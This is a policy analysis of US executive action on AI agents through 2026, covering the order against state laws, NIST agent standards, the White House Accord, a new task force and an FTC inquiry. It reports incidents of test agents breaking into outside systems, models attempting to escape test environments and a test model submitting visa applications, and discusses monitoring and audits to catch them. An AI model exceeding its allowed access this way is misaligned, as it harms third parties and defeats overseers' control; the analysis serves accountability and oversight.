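Verification on this scale would strain the AI Office. Its 36 evaluators would need about 19 weeks of full-time reading to spend ten minutes on each of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs. They would have to sample the runs or use software to search them, and they would still depend on the developer to supply a complete set. The Commission could start by asking for the records of a few known incidents and comparing them with the company's published account.

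## US executive policy on agents from December 2025 to December 2026

After the summer's incidents, the White House asked the companies that had received formal questions from the European Commission to sign a pledge. Over the year, President Trump also challenged state AI laws and ordered agencies to improve their cyber defences, while NIST began work on standards for agents. None of this requires the Ohio logistics company to log what its recruiting agent does. However, the Federal Trade Commission used legal compulsion against two developers, under a statute that long predates AI agents.

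### The December 2025 order against state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order that aims to replace differing state AI laws with a single, light national policy. The administration argues that 50 sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups. The order singles out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, on the ground that it could push models to give false answers. It gives federal officials these tasks:

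- The Attorney General sets up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department lists the state laws it considers onerous and withholds part of a federal broadband fund from states that have them.
- Other agencies consider similar conditions for the grants they control.
- The Federal Trade Commission explains when the federal ban on deception overrides a state law that makes developers alter truthful outputs.
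- Presidential advisers draft a federal statute that would override conflicting state laws, though not those on child safety or on a state's own use of AI.

The order binds only these officials. It doesn't require any developer or employer to keep a record or name a responsible person.

The order cannot repeal a state law. Federal law overrides state law when Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, has made a conflicting rule, and there is very little federal AI law that state laws could conflict with. The Attorney General created the task force in January 2026, but it still has to persuade judges that a state law is invalid. One argument the order suggests is that a state is unconstitutionally regulating commerce between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's pork rules even though most of the costs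 fell on farmers outside the state.

The funding conditions have a similar weakness. Congress set the terms of the broadband programme, so a state that lost money could argue that the Commerce Department had added a new condition of its own. The threat of losing money may still deter a legislature from passing an AI bill, because it can't know how such a case would end.

Only Congress could quickly settle whether state AI laws stand. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on them. The administration tried again in March 2026 with a national legislative framework (White House, 2026), which was still a proposal in July 2026. Without a federal statute that overrides it, a state AI law stays in force until a court blocks it or the state changes it.

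#### What applicants would lose

Many of the AI-specific duties on private employers come from state and city rules. If the Ohio company opened warehouses in three other places, it would have to do the following.

| Place | Duty | For the recruiting agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois | Tell applicants that the employer uses AI in hiring decisions, and avoid discriminatory effects | Applicant 212 learns that an AI system was involved |
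| California | Keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years | The scores, and probably the documents behind them, survive long enough for a complaint |
| New York City | Obtain an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools, publish a summary and notify candidates | An outsider compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity |

California's retention period is eight times the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. California's rule covers the result of an automated decision and the data used to make it, which would arguably include the earlier application the agent looked up for applicant 212. None of these rules requires a record of every tool call.

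If the task force defeated such rules in court, federal discrimination law would still protect applicants, but they would have less evidence for a claim because the December order contains no replacement for the notices, audits or records those rules require.

### NIST's three projects on agents

NIST, part of the Commerce Department, has done the federal government's most specific work on agents. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a request for information on the security of agents. The center asked about outside attacks, such as instructions hidden in a document, and about agents that cause harm without an attacker because they pursue a badly specified goal. It also asked how developers can test agents, restrict and monitor their access, and undo unwanted actions. It is easy to reverse a database entry made by the recruiting agent, but there is no good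 way to undo a rejection email it has sent.

In February NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which has three strands:

- support for industry-led standards, including US participation in international standards bodies;
- support for open protocols that let agents work with one another and with other software;
- research on agent security and identity.

The initiative is a programme of work, so a vendor can't yet comply with it or obtain a certificate for it.

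The third project matters most for accountability. For it, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, also in February, on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions. The right-hand column applies the paper's questions to the recruiting agent.

| Subject | What the paper asks | What an answer would settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | What information should identify an agent, and should the identity last or exist for one task only? | Whether each vacancy gets a separate agent identity |
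| Delegation | How does an agent show that it is acting on a person's behalf? | Whether the diploma service can see that the request comes from recruiter Marta Ruiz |
| Changing permissions | How should access change when the context changes? | Whether the agent can still email candidates after it opens a medical certificate |
| Logging | How can an organisation keep tamper-proof, verifiable records of an agent's actions and intent, and tie them to a person's authorisation? | Whether an investigator can connect the rejection to Ruiz's approval |

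The logging question covers why an agent acted and who delegated the task. Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't expressly require a record of either. The paper leaves the question open. It lists existing technical standards as candidates, such as OAuth for delegated access, but doesn't choose a log format or set a retention period. The center usually continues by building an example system with commercial products and then publishing a practical guide.

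All three projects are voluntary, so a vendor can ignore NIST's questions without breaking the law until a customer or another rule requires it to answer them. The recruiting vendor could use the table as a design checklist now, and the federal agency could write its own answers into the contract.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The June order deals mainly with models that are good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. According to its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), three departments had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework for developers. The framework is meant to work as follows:

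1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, using a threshold based on the model's ability to carry out cyber operations.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
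4. The developer and the government choose partners for early access, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure.

It is clear that the NSA director makes the decision, but outsiders can't check it because the benchmark is classified. The order doesn't ask developers to keep any particular records. It also states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. A developer can therefore refuse access without having to delay its model's release.

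The threshold concerns cyber capabilities, so it has little to do with fair hiring. The model behind the recruiting agent might meet the threshold because it can find software flaws, but the government's tests would not show how the finished agent ranks applicants.

The order's cyber defence provisions do bind agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 30 days to issue directives to civilian agencies, and the Treasury had the same time to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with companies that volunteer. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, confirms them and helps distribute patches. An agency that runs the recruiting agent might have to patch the agent's mail server, but the order doesn't require it to log the agent's emails.

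#### When an agent breaks into a computer

The order mentions agents once, in its section on crime. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing laws on computer intrusion, identity fraud and wire fraud against anyone who uses AI to break into systems. This group expressly includes people who use agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose.

This clearly covers a thief who sends an agent to steal applicants' medical certificates, but it fits poorly when nobody intended the break-in. The main computer-crime statute generally requires a person to have gained unauthorised access intentionally or knowingly, and an agent is not a person. If the recruiting agent found a password in an applicant's file and used it to enter a university's student records, prosecutors would have to show what someone at the vendor or employer knew and wanted. Evidence of ignored warnings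 might help. The section creates no new offence and does not require anyone to keep the evidence a prosecutor would need, so it adds very little for accidental intrusions.

### The June memorandum on national security

In June, President Trump also signed a memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence. It binds the departments and agencies that do this work and replaces a Biden-era memorandum, NSM-25. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, says that fielded systems must be robust, steerable and controllable, and that commanders, directors and agency heads remain accountable for meeting their obligations.

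This rule holds people responsible, which is sensible for agents. If a military logistics agent sent fuel to the wrong base, the commander could not escape responsibility by saying the software made the decision. But the fact sheet doesn't specify any records that would let an investigator reconstruct the agent's steps, so the commander might be accountable for an action without being able to explain it.

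The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The government has a good reason for this, because a supplier should not be able to switch off a system during an operation. But a developer that discovers dangerous behaviour in a model may need permission to correct the military version. A delay of several days could matter if the fault made an agent ignore its limits, so the approval process needs an emergency route.

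The secretary of war must update the directive on autonomy in weapon systems, and officials must review the main guidance every year. The recruiting agent does civilian work at a civilian agency, so the general OMB memoranda still apply to that agency.

### The White House Accord of 29 September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Three of the companies had already disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems.

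*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reproduces most of the accord, which calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits.

| Layer | Who does the work | What they examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | The company | The model's capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and whether it gets into systems in unintended ways |
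| Internal team | Company staff | Whether the controls, monitoring and detection work, and whether the company fixes problems |
| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Whether the controls, monitoring and detection work |
| Board committee | An independent committee of the company's directors | Reports from the control teams and the auditors, and whether the company fixes problems |

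The first layer applies during both training and deployment. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers a laboratory's own tests, but the Accord plainly covers the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused trouble.

The second layer requires a company to "empower an internal team" to check the controls, according to the quotations in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. This addresses a weakness that those incidents exposed. At OpenAI, leaders didn't know how serious one team's early warning signs were. A team with power over test runs might have stopped the agents, while one that could only write reports would probably have added another warning that went unread.

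#### Criteria, reports and breaches

The external auditor examines the company's controls, not the model. If a company's monitoring correctly flags 40 attempts by a model to leave its test environment, the auditor could report that the monitoring works very well even though the model is dangerous. The company's response to those attempts is then a matter for the internal team and the board committee.

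The four commitments set no criteria for passing an audit, name no standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework, and don't define how independent an auditor must be. By contrast, an accountant who audits a listed US company follows rules from an outside board that can inspect and discipline audit firms. The audit report is public, and the chief executive personally certifies the accounts. Under the Accord, the auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own directors, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish it or send it to the government.

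The Accord also sets no penalty for a breach. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding. If a signatory never hired an auditor, the Accord would give nobody the power to fine it or hold back a model. Customers who learned of the breach could buy elsewhere.

The recruiting vendor has no obligations under the Accord because it hasn't signed it and doesn't train frontier models. If its model comes from a signatory, the vendor should ask that developer for the audit report, though the developer can refuse.

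#### The order on terminology

On the same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in new official documents. The order binds the executive branch and changes terminology, not duties. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, and that the new term covers everything in the current statutory definition of AI.

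The substance may change later. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition, a period that ended on 28 November. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, some ordinary agents could fall outside laws that now cover them.

For now, the main effect of the "superintelligence" rebrand is confusion. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still write "AI". Developers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds, so the term poorly describes software that books interviews. The recruiting vendor should search federal tenders for both terms, and its contract should state that they mean the same thing.

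### The task force and the December deadlines

On 4 October President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". It reports to the President and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. That office has advised agencies on how to apply OMB's high-impact category to hiring.

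The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. It also agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. If the 120 days run from 15 October, they end on 12 February 2027.

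Michael's assignment could produce the most useful record. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action, but the meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Without a rule, the government has no fixed deadline to enforce, whereas the EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

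President Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

#### What six companies promised on 3 December

The Accord had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, when the task force met the signatories. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

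| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a test or a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish, and who sees the result |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the later steps may take |
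| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | How strict the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is keeping the Accord | What happens if the committee doesn't meet |

The order of the deadlines is awkward because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor would naturally check it against. That could be useful if the auditor helps spot gaps in the draft standards, but an auditor who helps write the standards is less independent when judging whether the company follows them.

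The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether controls work. In a statement quoted in a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the auditor will "monitor model safety". Monitoring suggests continuous access to a company's test runs, while an audit can consist of a visit and a sample of records. The difference is large for agents, since OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and an annual audit would almost certainly have fallen outside that period.

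The new dates are still an improvement on the usual voluntary pledge. On 1 January a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and even a refusal would be informative.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI companies under existing consumer protection law. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, CBS News reported. It had begun the inquiry in the summer and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

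The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Neither term requires a new AI statute.

- **Deception** is a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. An invented example is a developer that tells customers its test agents can't reach the internet after its own staff have seen one do so.
- **Unfairness** is a practice that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, which they can't reasonably avoid and which benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh.

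Deception is probably easier to prove, because the FTC can compare what a company said with its internal records. Unfairness is harder to prove when an agent breaks into another company's servers, because the FTC would have to identify an injury to consumers. Stolen customer data might count as one, but copied test answers probably would not.

Unlike the Accord, a subpoena compels a company to hand over relevant evidence, but the FTC can only obtain records that exist. The Act imposes no general duty to log an agent's actions, so a company that kept no records would frustrate the inquiry without necessarily breaking it, unless the company destroyed records after learning of the investigation.

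The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general ban. It more often negotiates an order requiring the company to make changes, and it can seek penalties if the company later violates that order. Its orders in data-security cases commonly last 20 years and require regular outside assessments. A similar order against a model developer could legally require that developer to undergo an audit that is voluntary under the Accord.

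The FTC might also be able to base a case on the Accord itself. Advertising that an independent auditor had approved a signatory's controls when no audit had taken place would be straightforward deception. Unfortunately, this gives signatories an incentive to reduce their risk by saying very little in public about their audits, even though the pledge is meant to build trust.

The task force wants laboratories to report problems early, but Ferguson, one of its leaders, also heads the FTC, which is investigating two of them. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to report only what it must. Clear rules on who receives incident reports and how the FTC may use them would make candid reporting more likely.

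### The dispute over voluntary measures

The administration believes that regulation would slow American companies in a technology the country needs to lead. In the June order, it refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". According to Wiley, Kratsios argued at the United Nations in September against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation. On this view, the government should test models, prosecute criminals and help companies defend themselves, while developers remain responsible for their own products.

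Supporters can also argue that the Accord is faster than legislation. The companies signed it in September and promised to have auditors within about three months. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for recruitment systems start in December 2027. A statute can set a test that soon becomes outdated, whereas the signatories agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve.

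Companies have a commercial reason to behave well, because an agent that breaks into a customer's systems is hard to sell. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing that "Safety is how trust is earned". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and that his adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The Accord's signatories also acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

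Critics reply that a pledge is least reliable when keeping it would hurt the company's business. Basu describes a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began to hack outside systems. The company had staff who saw the danger and a strong commercial interest in avoiding a scandal, but neither prevented the hacking. A board committee may do better, but its members still answer to a company that is racing its competitors.

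Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which signed the Accord, told reporters that it was only "a start". The Accord covers six companies, and Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. A developer that spends heavily on controls can lose customers to one that has promised nothing, which is a standard argument for a law that binds everyone. A voluntary policy also depends on who is in office. The Trump administration ended the Biden-era reporting duty on its first day, and a later president could abandon the task force just as quickly.

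Another gap is that the Accord concerns firms that develop frontier models, while most people will encounter agents through an employer, a shop or a bank. The recruiting agent can treat applicants unfairly even if its underlying model passes every cyber test. For private employers, state and city laws address this most directly, and they are the kind of law that the December 2025 order set out to challenge.

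The argument from speed is convincing for difficult technical questions, such as how to measure whether a model is likely to escape a test environment. Nobody has a settled answer, so a statute written in 2026 might require the wrong test. The argument is much less convincing for simple duties. A company can publish its auditor's name, report a break-in within five days or keep the record of a rejection without any new science. Illinois and California have already written such rules for hiring, and the administration could have asked Congress to adopt national versions before moving against the states.
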